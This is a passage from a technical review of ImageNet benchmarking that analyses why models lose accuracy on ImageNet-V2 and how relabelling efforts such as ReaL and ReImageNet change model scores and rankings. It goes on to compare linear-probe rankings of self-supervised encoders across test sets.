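To estimate the effect on accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues reweighted the ImageNet-V2 images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the validation set, then recalculated each model's accuracy. They did this in three ways.

| Method | Remaining drop (points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 ± 1.0 |
| Reweighting by the frequencies from 40 workers | 5.7 |
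| The same, corrected with the jackknife | 4.6 |
| Statistical model of the true frequencies | 3.6 ± 1.5 |

The first correction still has the bias it is meant to remove, because 40 workers also give a noisy estimate. The jackknife repeats the calculation with one judgment per image left out and uses the change to extrapolate towards an unlimited number of workers. It assumes that the bias shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of workers. Engstrom and colleagues found that this was only nearly true, and that the jackknife probably corrects too little. The last method, which is separate from the other two, fits one smooth curve to the true frequencies in each test set and another to the models' accuracy at each frequency, and treats the workers' judgments as random draws. Its result depends on the types of curve, although changing their number of parameters made little difference.

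By the last estimate, the bias accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. It also accounts for much of the steepness of the slope, which fell from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09 after the correction for the models in this study. A slope of 1 is still no evidence of growing overfitting, but we can no longer say that gains on the validation set bring even larger gains on new images. The fall in the slope fits the difficulty model, in which a smaller difference in difficulty brings the slope closer to 1.

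Constant overfitting can account for at most the remaining 3.6 points, unless the reweighted images are easier than the validation images in some other way. Engstrom and colleagues name two other biases, which they did not model, that may explain part of the remainder. First, some workers select images more readily than others, which adds noise. Second, the validation images have passed two rounds of judgment, ImageNet's original one and the new one, while the ImageNet-V2 images have passed only the new one.

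### Images with several valid labels

Neither selection frequency nor difficulty explains what makes the new images hard. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) propose in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that much of the difficulty comes from the scoring. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard, a screen and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet classes. If the label is "desk", top-1 accuracy counts "keyboard" as an error. A test set with more such images will produce lower scores even if the models recognise objects just as well.

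Anzaku and colleagues tested 315 models, including the 100 with the highest validation accuracy in a large public library. For the validation set they used the ReaL labels, which list several labels for about 16% of the images. For ImageNet-V2 they used labels from an earlier project by some of the same researchers, which list several for about 48%. The drop in top-1 accuracy ranged from 6 to 14 points. Under ReaL accuracy, which accepts any of the listed labels, the drop ranged from 0 to 11 points, and for 78 models it was below 1 point. They conclude that the drop comes largely from scoring with single labels.

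The comparison between 16% and 48% is weak because different people produced the two sets of labels by different methods. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the ImageNet-V2 labels were made. For each image, two annotators chose from the 20 most likely classes according to EVA-02, one of the most accurate ImageNet models. A more experienced annotator revised the result if they disagreed or left out the original label, as they did for 6,425 of the 10,000 images. ReaL's annotators chose from only eight candidates. A longer list gives annotators more chances to find a second label, and every additional label makes ReaL accuracy more lenient. Using EVA-02 may also favour models that make similar mistakes, since their answers are likely to be on the list.

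Other projects show how much the annotation method matters. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had the same people label images from both test sets under the same rules. The table compares the shares of images with several valid labels. For Shankar and colleagues, who sampled 1,000 images per test set, it uses the figures Anzaku and colleagues cite from the supplement.

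| Source of the labels | Validation set | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 16% | not labelled |
| Earlier project on ImageNet-V2 | not labelled | 48% |
| Shankar and colleagues, samples of 1,000 | 30.0% | 34.4% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 33.3% | not labelled |

The share ranges from 16% to 33.3% for the same validation images. With the same annotators for both sets, the sets differ by 4.4 points instead of 32, and 4.4 points is barely more than the sampling error for samples of this size.

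How much the argument can explain depends on the size of this difference. Suppose that a model's top-1 accuracy is 50 points lower on images with several labels than on images with one, and that both accuracies are the same in the two test sets. If the share of images with several labels rose by 32 percentage points, the model's overall accuracy would fall by 16 points, more than the whole drop. If the share rose by 4.4 percentage points, accuracy would fall by 2.2 points, and by at most 4.4 points even if the model failed on every image with several labels.

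Anzaku and colleagues also compared images with the same number of labels and found similar ReaL accuracy in the two sets. But when they checked whether a model's top predictions included all of an image's labels, the median result was mostly lower on ImageNet-V2. They accept that the number of labels does not explain the entire drop. This comparison doesn't solve the problem of unequal annotation either. If annotators add labels more readily for one set, more of its cluttered photographs leave the one-label group, and the remaining images in that group are easier.

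### Models and people under the same rules

Shankar and colleagues provide a better test, because they measured accuracy with their own labels for both sets. Three of them reviewed every distinct prediction that 72 models had made on 40,683 images and marked each one as correct or incorrect. Five of the researchers later trained at length on ImageNet's classes and then labelled 1,000 images from each test set. The table shows the share of images for which each model or person gave an accepted label, and the fall on the probit scale calculated from those shares. FixRes is a model pretrained on about a billion Instagram images, and AdvProp is another leading model from that time.

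| Model or person | Validation set (%) | ImageNet-V2 (%) | Fall on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 0.31 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 0.33 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 0.44 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.05 |
| Most accurate person | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.11 |

All the models still lost 5 to 8 points, while none of the five people lost a full point. The models' loss is smaller than the 11 to 14 points under top-1 accuracy, but more lenient scoring raises accuracy on both sets, and near 100% the same increase in difficulty lowers accuracy by fewer points. The smaller loss therefore doesn't show that single labels explain about half of the drop. On the probit scale, AlexNet, VGG-19 and the best model in Recht and colleagues' study fell by 0.31 to 0.36 under top-1 accuracy. The falls in the table are no smaller, so there is no sign that accepting several labels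 makes ImageNet-V2 less hard relative to the validation set. But with 1,000 images per set, each fall in the table has a margin of error of at least 0.13, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

It is also unclear which version of ImageNet-V2 the 1,000 images came from. Shankar and colleagues annotated images from all three versions. An even mixture would have reduced top-1 accuracy by only about 4 points on average, but the losses were 5 to 8 points, so most of the images probably came from the matched-frequency version. If some came from the easier versions, the true drop is larger than the table shows.

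### How the explanations fit together

Overfitting to the validation set is the least supported explanation for the drop. The stable rankings and the slope are evidence against a large overfitting effect that grows over time. A large constant effect is also unlikely, because only a small part of the drop remains after Engstrom and colleagues' correction. Overfitting could still account for a few points.

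Matching bias is the best-supported explanation, because the repeated measurement reversed the order of the two sets and the original data show the same bias. It explains how harder images entered the test set, so it is a cause of the distribution gap rather than an alternative to it. It does not explain why models find those images hard, and they remain harder for any model tested on ImageNet-V2 as it stands.

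These images may be hard partly because they have several valid labels. A photograph with the labelled object in the background is likely to show other ImageNet classes too, and workers may overlook the labelled object and not select the image. The same photograph would then have both a low selection frequency and extra labels. We therefore can't add the 8.1 points from matching bias to an estimate of the effect of extra labels, because the same images would count twice. Neither Engstrom and colleagues nor Anzaku and colleagues controlled for the other factor. Plain label errors overlap with both factors, and Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 images are mislabelled.

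The trained labellers did equally well on both sets, even though the crowd workers selected the ImageNet-V2 images less often. But the two groups had different tasks. The workers decided whether an image showed one particular class, while the labellers could name any class that applied and had practised on ImageNet's fine distinctions. The labellers' results show that someone with enough practice can classify the new images as well as the old ones, which none of the 72 models did.

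Nearly all the models in these studies were trained end to end, with the encoder and classifier learning from the labels together, unlike in a linear probe. The models most like probes in Recht and colleagues' tests were Fisher vectors, an older family that computes features by a hand-designed recipe and usually feeds them to a linear classifier. The best of them fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, or 0.32 on the probit scale, in line with the neural networks. Matching bias and extra labels come from the images, so they should also lower the scores of linear probes. The evidence on overfitting is harder to apply to probes, because it depends on how researchers tuned the models, and searching for the best probe on the validation images is a different kind of tuning.

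## Relabelling the validation set, from ReaL to ReImageNet

Top-1 accuracy treats the original label of each validation image as the only right answer. Several research groups have re-examined the images to check this, and two of them covered the whole set, producing the ReaL labels in 2020 and the ReImageNet labels in 2026. These labels change the scores of most models and, in one prominent comparison, which model does better.

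### Three faults in the original labels

*Are we done with ImageNet?* describes three faults in the labels. They result from the list of classes and from the original labelling procedure, in which workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed class per image.

Many photographs show several objects but have only one label. One picture labelled "hammer" also shows a screwdriver, a power drill and a carpenter's kit, which are all ImageNet classes.

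Some labels are wrong because the workers had no alternatives to compare them with, and the labels seemed plausible on their own. One validation image labelled "quill" shows a feather boa, and another labelled "passenger car", meaning a railway carriage, shows a school bus.

Finally, some ImageNet classes are duplicates in practice, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, explain that "sunglass" was supposed to mean a lens for starting fires, but both classes ended up with pictures of sunglasses. A model can only guess the label of such a picture, or learn which kinds of pictures tend to have each label.

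### How the ReaL team collected new labels

People can't choose reliably from 1,000 classes at once, so the ReaL team used models to shortlist labels for each image. They began with 19 models. Each list included the original label, every model's top prediction, and other classes to which a model gave an unusually high score. This produced an average of 13 candidates per image, which was too many for people to check.

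Five computer vision experts labelled 256 images to help shorten the lists. The team then searched all subsets of the 19 models for the one whose candidates contained the fewest wrong labels while covering at least 97% of the labels the experts accepted. The chosen subset had six models, including VGG-16 and BiT-L, a large network from Google. Their lists averaged 7.4 candidates, of which the experts accepted 28.3%.

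All the models agreed with the original label on 25,111 images, and the team kept those labels without review. Five raters from a crowdsourcing platform judged each of the other 24,889 images. They saw up to eight candidate labels at a time and answered yes, no or maybe for each.

The team combined the raters' answers using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. It treats both the correct labels and each rater's error rate as unknown, and finds the values that make the observed answers most probable. Raters who often contradict the others therefore count for less. For images originally labelled as animals, the team added the original label as a sixth vote, because crowd workers often cannot tell similar species apart. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the remaining 3,163 images, which had no accepted label.

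### Two effects in one number

ReaL accuracy is the share of the 46,837 remaining images whose accepted labels include the model's top prediction. It is usually higher than validation accuracy. A ResNet-50 scores 76.10% on the original labels and 82.94% on ReaL. The 6.84-point rise combines the effects of changing the labels and removing images.

Let A be the model's accuracy on all 50,000 images with the original labels, and q its accuracy on the 3,163 dropped images, also with the original labels. Its accuracy on the remaining images, before any label changes, is then

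A + 0.0675 × (A − q),

where 0.0675 is 3,163 divided by 46,837. If ResNet-50 matched the original label on half of the dropped images, removing them would raise its score by 1.8 points, and the new labels would account for the other 5.1.

Relabelling raises a model's score where raters accepted an answer that used to count as wrong, and lowers it where they rejected an original label that the model had predicted. The original labels, scored as if they were a model's predictions, have a ReaL accuracy of only 90.02%, so raters rejected the original label on about 4,670 of the remaining images.

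Two models in the study, Noisy Student (90.55%) and BiT-L (90.54%), scored slightly higher on ReaL than the original labels did. Noisy Student's half-point lead over the original labels is larger than the margin of sampling error. That margin is at most 0.32 points, because the model and the labels can differ in correctness only on images where they disagree, which are at most about 12% of the set. Noisy Student leads BiT-L by 0.83 points on the original labels but by only 0.01 on ReaL.

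### Signs that models learn labelling habits

The ReaL team ordered its models by validation accuracy and fitted one line to the weaker half and another to the stronger half. Each extra point of validation accuracy corresponded to 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker models, but only 0.51 among the stronger ones. For example, ResNet-50 is 4.5 points better than VGG-16 on the original labels and 3.9 points better on ReaL. Noisy Student is 4.2 points better than Assemble ResNet-152, another strong model, on the original labels but only 1.9 points better on ReaL.

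This can happen when a model changes its answer from "monitor" to "desktop computer" on a photograph that shows both and is labelled "desktop computer". Its validation accuracy rises, but its ReaL accuracy stays the same. Rater errors may also contribute, because they limit how high a very good model can score. Shankar and colleagues found an almost perfectly linear relationship between top-1 accuracy and accuracy on their own multi-label annotations, with few changes in rank. Their 72 models date from 2012 to 2018, so both results can be right if the relationship weakened only among the strongest models of 2019 and 2020.

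More direct evidence comes from classes that often appear together. Of the images labelled "desktop computer", 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. The ReaL team calculated that a model picking one of the accepted labels at random would match the original label on 29.9% of these images. Noisy Student and Assemble ResNet-152 both matched it on 71.1%, and even VGG-16 matched it on 60.0%. With at most 50 images per class, the three models' figures are uncertain by about 13 points, but all are far above 29.9%. The best models also beat random choice across the 253 classes that the team examined for this kind of ambiguity.

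The comparison does not prove that the models use arbitrary cues. It would be reasonable for a model to name the most prominent object rather than pick one at random, and in a photograph found by searching for "desktop computer", that may well be the computer. Still, whatever cue a model uses, its top-1 accuracy rises when it correctly guesses which search term produced a photograph.

The team also trained a ResNet-50 for 900 epochs instead of 90. Its median accuracy over three runs fell by 0.1 points on the original labels and by 0.9 on ReaL. The network had evidently fitted errors in the training labels. The original validation labels share those errors, so accuracy on them barely fell.

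Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, found a similar pattern across 962 models. As accuracy rose, the number of apparent errors caused by missing labels first grew and then shrank. They attribute the decline to models learning which of several valid labels ImageNet tends to use. Missing labels still accounted for up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors.

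### What the ReaL procedure missed

ReaL's raters could accept only labels that models had proposed, and they never saw half of the images. Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, checked ReaL by inspecting 250 images, 50 from each of five groups. They estimate that 64% of the dropped images do contain an object from an ImageNet class, and that ReaL lacks at least one valid label on 12.3% of all images. The 64% estimate has a margin of error of about 13 points because it comes from only 50 images, but many of the dropped images were clearly usable.

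ReaL's own figures also suggest that some labels are missing. If the experts accepted 28.3% of 7.4 candidates per image, they found about two valid labels for each, whereas the finished set has 1.23 per remaining image. Part of this gap may be because the 256 images the experts labelled were more cluttered than average.

When the list of accepted labels comes from older models' predictions, a newer model can be marked wrong for a correct answer that none of them proposed. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, measured this effect on the 20,000 validation images that Shankar and colleagues had annotated. They examined all 676 apparent mistakes made by a vision transformer with three billion parameters. In 221 cases, no earlier model had made the same prediction, so no person had judged it. A panel of five found that in 140 of these cases the prediction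 was correct or the original label was wrong.

A closer look at the other 536 apparent mistakes showed that 158 of them were also correct, because the earlier reviewers had overlooked an object or applied a definition inconsistently. These corrections raised the model's measured accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. At this level of accuracy, an outdated benchmark can hide much of the remaining progress.

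### How the ReImageNet team worked

Volkov and colleagues relabelled the images from scratch. They trained seven annotators in-house and divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that one person could learn the distinctions within a group. Before labelling anything, annotators studied the pictures in each class and wrote a working definition. If the class name did not fit the pictures, they usually changed the name. For instance, the class "ear, spike" nominally means a spike of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn.

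The annotators then drew a box around each object and gave it one or more labels. They could consult five boxes proposed by a detection model and the 20 most likely classes according to OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images to captions. Unlike ReaL's raters, they could also add classes that no model had suggested.

At first, annotators labelled every object they could find, including some that covered only a few dozen pixels and were recognisable only from context. The labels depended on how hard each person looked, so the team restricted the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately. Annotators' questions led to further changes, such as marking toys and drawings separately from real objects. A second round of checking, which uses suggestions from language models that accept images as well as text, is still under way. The published figures therefore differ slightly. The dataset's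 page, *ReImageNet*, lists 32.7% of images with several labels and 4.7% with none, while the paper gives 33.3% and 3.8%.

The paper estimates that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, counting three kinds of image. On 2,763 images, the annotators found one valid class, and it was not the original label. On 1,387, they found several valid classes, and the original label was not among them. Another 1,886 show no ImageNet class. These 6,036 images are 12.1% of the set. Among images with at least one valid class, 8.6% have a wrong original label.

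Like ReaL accuracy, the main score counts any accepted label as correct and leaves out images that have none. It also treats classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" as interchangeable, whether it uses the old labels or the new ones. The published results let readers separate the effect of removing images from the effect of changing labels. The table shows accuracy in percent for EVA-02, a leading model trained on ImageNet's labels, and for two multimodal language models.

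| Model | Original labels, all images | Original labels, images with a valid class | New labels, same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.73 | 91.33 | 91.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.32 | 72.54 | 77.64 |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.77 | 70.95 | 77.04 |

Nearly all of EVA-02's small gain comes from removing images, while the language models gain mostly from the new labels. The first two columns imply that EVA-02 matched the original label on about 75% of the 1,886 removed images, and the language models on about 40%. The annotators may have been too strict with some of these images, since even the language models often agreed with the original label. But EVA-02's much higher rate is hard to explain unless it learned how ImageNet's labels are assigned from the more than one million examples it had seen.

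### How DINOv3 and SigLIP2 changed places

With the original labels, DINOv3 leads SigLIP2, an encoder trained to match images to captions, by 86.49% to 85.82%. With the new labels, it trails by 87.69% to 88.43%. Both comparisons use the same 48,114 images, so removing images didn't cause the reversal. Sampling error can't explain either gap, because the margin of error on the difference would be less than half a point even if the two models never made a mistake on the same image.

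The next table breaks down the result under the new labels. The last column shows how many images SigLIP2 is ahead by, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Images | Number | DINOv3 (%) | SigLIP2 (%) | SigLIP2's lead (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One valid class, original label right | 28,685 | 94.08 | 93.55 | −152 |
| One valid class, original label wrong | 2,763 | 35.87 | 42.96 | +196 |
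| Several valid classes, original label among them | 15,279 | 90.29 | 91.75 | +223 |
| Several valid classes, original label not among them | 1,387 | 30.06 | 36.63 | +91 |

DINOv3 is still better on the simplest images, which show one class and whose original label was correct. The models are practically tied on the full set of images with one valid class, at 88.97% for DINOv3 and 89.11% for SigLIP2. SigLIP2's clear lead therefore depends on images with several valid classes.

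The paper's supplement shows that the two encoders were paired with very different classifiers, neither of them a linear probe, so the result does not establish that SigLIP2 has better features that faulty labels had concealed. The seven-billion-parameter version of DINOv3 used a vote among the 11 nearest neighbours, while SigLIP2 matched each image to the closest class name. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of 625 classes by the same group, reports that the neighbours come from ImageNet's training set. DINOv3's classifier therefore inherits patterns in ImageNet's labels, which SigLIP2's classifier does not use.

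That earlier study also tested a version of DINOv3 that matches images to text. With the new labels, its accuracy rose by 4.1 points, from 80.96% to 85.02%, while the nearest-neighbour version of DINOv3 gained only 1.4 points and SigLIP2 gained 3.5. These figures count every answer as correct on images without a valid class, so they are not comparable with the later ones, but all three models were scored the same way. Although the text-matching DINOv3 was a smaller encoder, which makes the comparison imperfect, its gain was much closer to SigLIP2's than to the nearest-neighbour version's. Its mistakes also resembled SigLIP2's, while the nearest-neighbour version's mistakes resembled those of models trained on ImageNet's labels.

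The reversal is therefore probably due more to the classifiers than to the encoders. A linear probe learns from the same training labels as the nearest-neighbour vote, and can learn the same patterns from them. If both encoders were tested with linear probes, both would have this advantage on the original labels, and their order might be the same on the new ones. The choice of the number of neighbours can't have caused the reversal, because Volkov and colleagues chose it by accuracy on the new labels, which could only have helped DINOv3 there.

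### The influence of model suggestions

The suggestions shown to annotators may have favoured SigLIP2. OpenCLIP, like SigLIP2, was trained on captioned images, and the two may tend to detect the same objects. An annotator hesitating between two classes could have chosen one because it was on the list. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may nudge annotators, even though the suggestions were optional and did not show which model they came from.

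A trial in the 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues shows how much suggestions can change annotators' labels. Annotators re-examined images on which their first labels disagreed with ImageNet's. For each image, they saw the old label, their own earlier label and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP2, in random order and without the sources identified. On about half of the images where GPT-4o had disagreed with the earlier labels, they adopted its answer or added it to their own. GPT-4o's accuracy on these difficult images rose from 34% to 55% when measured against the revised labels.

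Much of this surely corrected real errors, because the annotators rejected GPT-4o's answer in many other cases. But annotators recognise correct answers more often from a model whose answers appear on the screen than from one whose answers do not. The trial had no control, such as plausible wrong answers mixed in with the real ones, to measure how easily annotators were swayed.

Labels from an expert provide some evidence that suggestions don't fully explain the reversal. For *Flaws of ImageNet*, an expert relabelled four classes from the weasel family. On 159 of these images, DINOv3 with a nearest-neighbour classifier scored 71% and SigLIP2 scored 67% under the original labels. Under the expert's labels, DINOv3 scored 80% and SigLIP2 scored 89%, so the order changed in the same direction. The sample is small, and these classes are unusually problematic.

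### Does accepting any label make the test too easy?

A model gets full credit for naming any accepted object, even a minor one in the background. On images with several valid classes, a large share of the credit comes from objects other than the largest. When Volkov and colleagues accepted only the label of the object with the largest box on these images, SigLIP2 scored 57.28%. Its score rose to 81.60% when they accepted the two largest objects, and to 87.16% when they accepted all of them. DINOv3's scores were 55.83%, 79.62% and 85.28%.

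Both models were less accurate on images with five valid classes than on those with two, even though more labels were accepted as correct. Accuracy fell from 86.27% to 82.54% for DINOv3 and from 87.11% to 86.35% for SigLIP2. Scenes with many objects are harder to recognise, which seems to offset the larger number of correct answers. We can't tell from these figures how large each effect is.

Volkov and colleagues also built a stricter test from the boxes. They discarded boxes that already overlapped and enlarged each of the others as far as possible without touching another. This left 38,628 crops with exactly one annotated object. SigLIP2 scored 77.95% on them, DINOv3 74.41% and EVA-02 77.81%, so EVA-02 lost the lead of almost three points it had over SigLIP2 on whole images. Cropping avoids the problem of several valid answers, but it also removes part of the scene, which may lower accuracy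 more for a model trained on whole photographs. The lower scores are therefore not a measure of accuracy on ordinary images without the leniency.

### Why relabelling projects disagree

Two other sets of labels are well known besides ReaL, ReImageNet and the annotations by Shankar and colleagues. According to Peychev and colleagues, Tsipras and colleagues collected multi-label annotations for 10,000 validation images, while Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to find suspicious labels and had crowd workers check them. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that over 5.8% of the original labels are wrong, about half of ReImageNet's figure.

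Volkov and colleagues scored the same EVA-02 predictions against all of these labels. The last two columns give accuracy in percent, leaving out images with no valid label in the set used.

| Set of labels | Images covered | Images with several labels | EVA-02 with these labels | EVA-02 with ReImageNet's labels, same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 | 11.0% | 76.85 | 78.65 |
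| ReaL | 50,000 | 14.9% | 91.39 | 91.38 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 96.34 | 91.18 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | 84.70 | 91.01 |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 33.3% | 91.38 | 91.38 |

The lowest multi-label rate comes from images chosen because their labels looked wrong, so it does not describe the whole validation set. The other rates depend heavily on how many images people examined and how many candidate labels they considered. ReaL's 14.9% is a share of all 50,000 images, including those that raters did not review, which each have one label by design. About 30% of the images that raters did review have several labels, which is close to ReImageNet's rate.

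Label sets with similar multi-label rates can still give different scores. EVA-02's accuracy differs by almost 12 points between the labels of Shankar and colleagues and those of Tsipras and colleagues, although with ReImageNet's labels it is about 91% on both groups of images. Shankar and colleagues individually judged every prediction made by their collection of models, so plausible answers had a good chance of being accepted. Scores with ReaL and ReImageNet are nearly identical, but the two sets of labels disagree about individual images in ways that happen to cancel out.

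*Flaws of ImageNet* reports that 57.2% of the validation images had been reviewed by more than one project before ReImageNet. The projects gave identical labels to only 33% of the validation set, so they disagreed on about two fifths of the images they shared. Where they agreed, the original label was correct for nearly 94% of the images.

Many disagreements are about how a class is defined, not what the picture shows. The class "black-footed ferret" is named after an endangered wild species, but 80% of its validation images show domestic ferrets and only one shows the species itself. An expert who follows the definition finds 2% of the labels correct. Kisel and colleagues later renamed the class "domestic ferret", which makes most of the labels correct. Both decisions are reasonable, but they lead to very different error rates. The ReImageNet annotators were not wildlife experts and relied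 on online references, so their labels for similar species are less trustworthy than those for everyday objects.

### Label errors in ImageNet-V2

Volkov and colleagues estimated indirectly that at least 436 ImageNet-V2 images are mislabelled, since they did not relabel that dataset. They took two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and a larger SigLIP2, and looked only at images on which both predicted the same class. On the original validation set, the shared prediction was wrong for 4.74% of these images, according to ReImageNet's labels. On ImageNet-V2, the models agreed on 6,801 images, and their shared prediction differed from the given label for 11.15% of them.

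If the models are wrong together equally often on both sets, 4.74 of the 11.15 points are the models' own errors and the rest must be faults in the labels:

(11.15% − 4.74%) × 6,801 = 436.

Volkov and colleagues call this estimate a lower bound because it ignores label errors among the 3,199 images on which the models disagreed. But it is a lower bound only if the error rates are equal, and evidence from ImageNet-V2 suggests they are not. Shankar and colleagues found that every model they tested was less accurate on the new images, even with carefully reviewed labels. If both models were wrong on 7% of the images they agreed on, the estimate would fall to 282, and at 9% to 146.

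The two percentages also come from different kinds of labels, because ReImageNet allows several per image and ImageNet-V2 only one. If both models predict "keyboard" for a photograph that shows a keyboard and a desk but is labelled only "desk", the calculation counts the incomplete label as an error. The figure of 436 is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong or incomplete among the images on which the models agree. A more reliable estimate would require people to relabel ImageNet-V2 under the same rules as the validation set.

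## The same linear probes scored on the validation set, ReaL and V2

Most of the evidence on ImageNet-V2 and ReaL in the last two sections came from networks trained end to end. This section uses linear-probe results to check whether the ranking of encoders on V2 and ReaL differs from their ranking on the validation set by more than chance would explain.

### Twelve ResNet-50 encoders

New self-supervised methods often beat their predecessors on the validation set by about one point. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, tested whether such gains carry over to similar datasets. They used twelve published ResNet-50 encoders, all pretrained on ImageNet's training images without labels. Many came without a linear classifier, so the researchers trained one for each encoder, using the recipe from that encoder's original paper. The table shows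 the same classifiers' accuracy, in percent, on three sets.

| Encoder | Validation set | ReaL | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 81.4 | 61.4 |
| SwAV | 75.0 | 81.3 | 61.3 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 81.3 | 61.1 |
| Barlow Twins | 73.2 | 80.0 | 59.6 |
| VICReg | 73.2 | 79.7 | 59.8 |
| BYOL | 73.1 | 80.1 | 59.7 |
| OBoW | 72.8 | 79.4 | 59.8 |
| DeepCluster | 70.0 | 77.5 | 56.7 |
| SimSiam | 67.8 | 74.8 | 54.3 |
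| SimCLR | 67.5 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| PCL | 66.8 | 74.2 | 53.3 |
| SeLa | 66.5 | 74.0 | 53.4 |

DINO, SwAV and MoCo are the top three on every set. Barlow Twins, VICReg, BYOL and OBoW always take places four to seven, DeepCluster is always eighth, and the remaining four always come last. The smallest gap between two of these groups is 1.2 points on the validation set and on ReaL, and 1.3 on ImageNet-V2. Even on ImageNet-V2, which is small, sampling error could explain a 1.3-point gap only if one probe were right and the other wrong on more than 44% of the images, almost as often as would happen if their mistakes were unrelated.

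Encoders change rank between the three sets only within these groups, and most of the changes mean little. Barlow Twins falls from fourth on the validation set to seventh on ImageNet-V2, but it trails the fourth-placed encoder there by only 0.2 points, or 20 of the 10,000 images. In a paired comparison, that gap would exceed sampling error only if one probe was right and the other wrong on about 100 images or fewer, and for two unrelated encoders the number is surely far higher.

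MoCo trails DINO by 0.7 points on the validation set, about twice the margin of error if exactly one of the two probes is right on 15% of the images. On ReaL it trails by only 0.1, so much of DINO's lead seems to come from matching the original label on images where MoCo predicts another acceptable one. SimCLR leads SeLa by 1.0 points on the validation set but trails it by 0.6 on ImageNet-V2. Under the same assumption, the margin of error on that 1.6-point swing is about 0.8. Twelve encoders make 66 pairs, so a few swings should exceed their margins by chance, but a swing of twice the margin is probably real.

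### Where the large rank changes occur

The study's title suggests that rankings on ImageNet are close to a lottery, an impression that comes mainly from test sets other than the validation set, ReaL and V2. Ozbulak and colleagues also tested the probes on ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 51,000 black-and-white sketches, and ImageNet-Rendition, which has 30,000 artworks and other depictions of 200 of the classes. The next table gives Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from the published ranks.

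| Test sets compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Validation set and ReaL | 0.97 |
| Validation set and ImageNet-V2 | 0.92 |
| ReaL and ImageNet-V2 | 0.91 |
| Validation set and renditions | 0.60 |
| Validation set and sketches | 0.62 |
| Renditions and sketches | 0.98 |

DINO falls from first place to seventh on renditions and eighth on sketches, and SwAV falls almost as far. MoCo ranks first on both, with 24.4% on renditions and 26.1% on sketches, compared with 18.9% and 19.2% for DINO. Gaps of five to seven points on tens of thousands of images can't be sampling error. DINO's exact place among the weaker encoders is less certain, because four of them score between 18.7% and 19.0% on renditions. The near-perfect agreement between renditions and sketches suggests that both measure much the same ability, which the three photographic columns hardly measure. Marks and colleagues found the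 same division when they compared changes of category with changes of style.

To avoid relying on one benchmark, Ozbulak and colleagues try two ways of combining the scores on all the alternative test sets into a single number. The first is an average weighted by the number of images in each set. Sketches and renditions make up more than half of that average and ImageNet-V2 less than 7%, so MoCo ranks first largely because of its scores on sketches and renditions. The second is the geometric mean, in which low scores count heavily. OBoW ranks first on this measure because it scores 3.3% on a set of photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50, while the others score between 1.1% and 2.4%. Someone comparing encoders for photographs would learn more from the separate scores than from either combination.

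### Probes next to networks trained end to end

Recht and colleagues fitted a line to supervised models that predicts ImageNet-V2 accuracy from validation accuracy. For DINO's validation accuracy of 75.1%, the line predicts 1.11 × 75.1 − 20.2 = 63.2% on ImageNet-V2, but the probe scored 61.4%. The table shows the same calculation for all twelve encoders.

| Encoder | Predicted (%) | Observed (%) | Difference (points) |
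|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 63.2 | 61.4 | −1.8 |
| SwAV | 63.1 | 61.3 | −1.8 |
| MoCo | 62.4 | 61.1 | −1.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 61.1 | 59.6 | −1.5 |
| VICReg | 61.1 | 59.8 | −1.3 |
| BYOL | 60.9 | 59.7 | −1.2 |
| OBoW | 60.6 | 59.8 | −0.8 |
| DeepCluster | 57.5 | 56.7 | −0.8 |
| SimSiam | 55.1 | 54.3 | −0.8 |
| SimCLR | 54.7 | 52.8 | −1.9 |
| PCL | 53.9 | 53.3 | −0.6 |
| SeLa | 53.6 | 53.4 | −0.2 |

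Every probe scores below the prediction, by 1.2 points on average. Chance in the selection of images is a poor explanation, since the supervised models used to fit the line were tested on the same 10,000 images. The use of a straight line doesn't explain the gap either, because the probes also tend to drop more on the probit scale, by 0.34 to 0.39 compared with 0.31 to 0.36 for three of the supervised models.

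Tuning on the validation images could account for part of the shortfall. The probing recipes come from papers in which settings were chosen by validation accuracy. If the newer and better methods had been tuned more, the shortfall should grow with accuracy, and apart from SimCLR it roughly does. A line fitted to the twelve probes has a slope of 1.02, compared with 1.11 for the supervised models. But with only twelve points, the slope is uncertain by about ±0.09, so the difference may be chance. The supervised models had also been selected for years on the same images.

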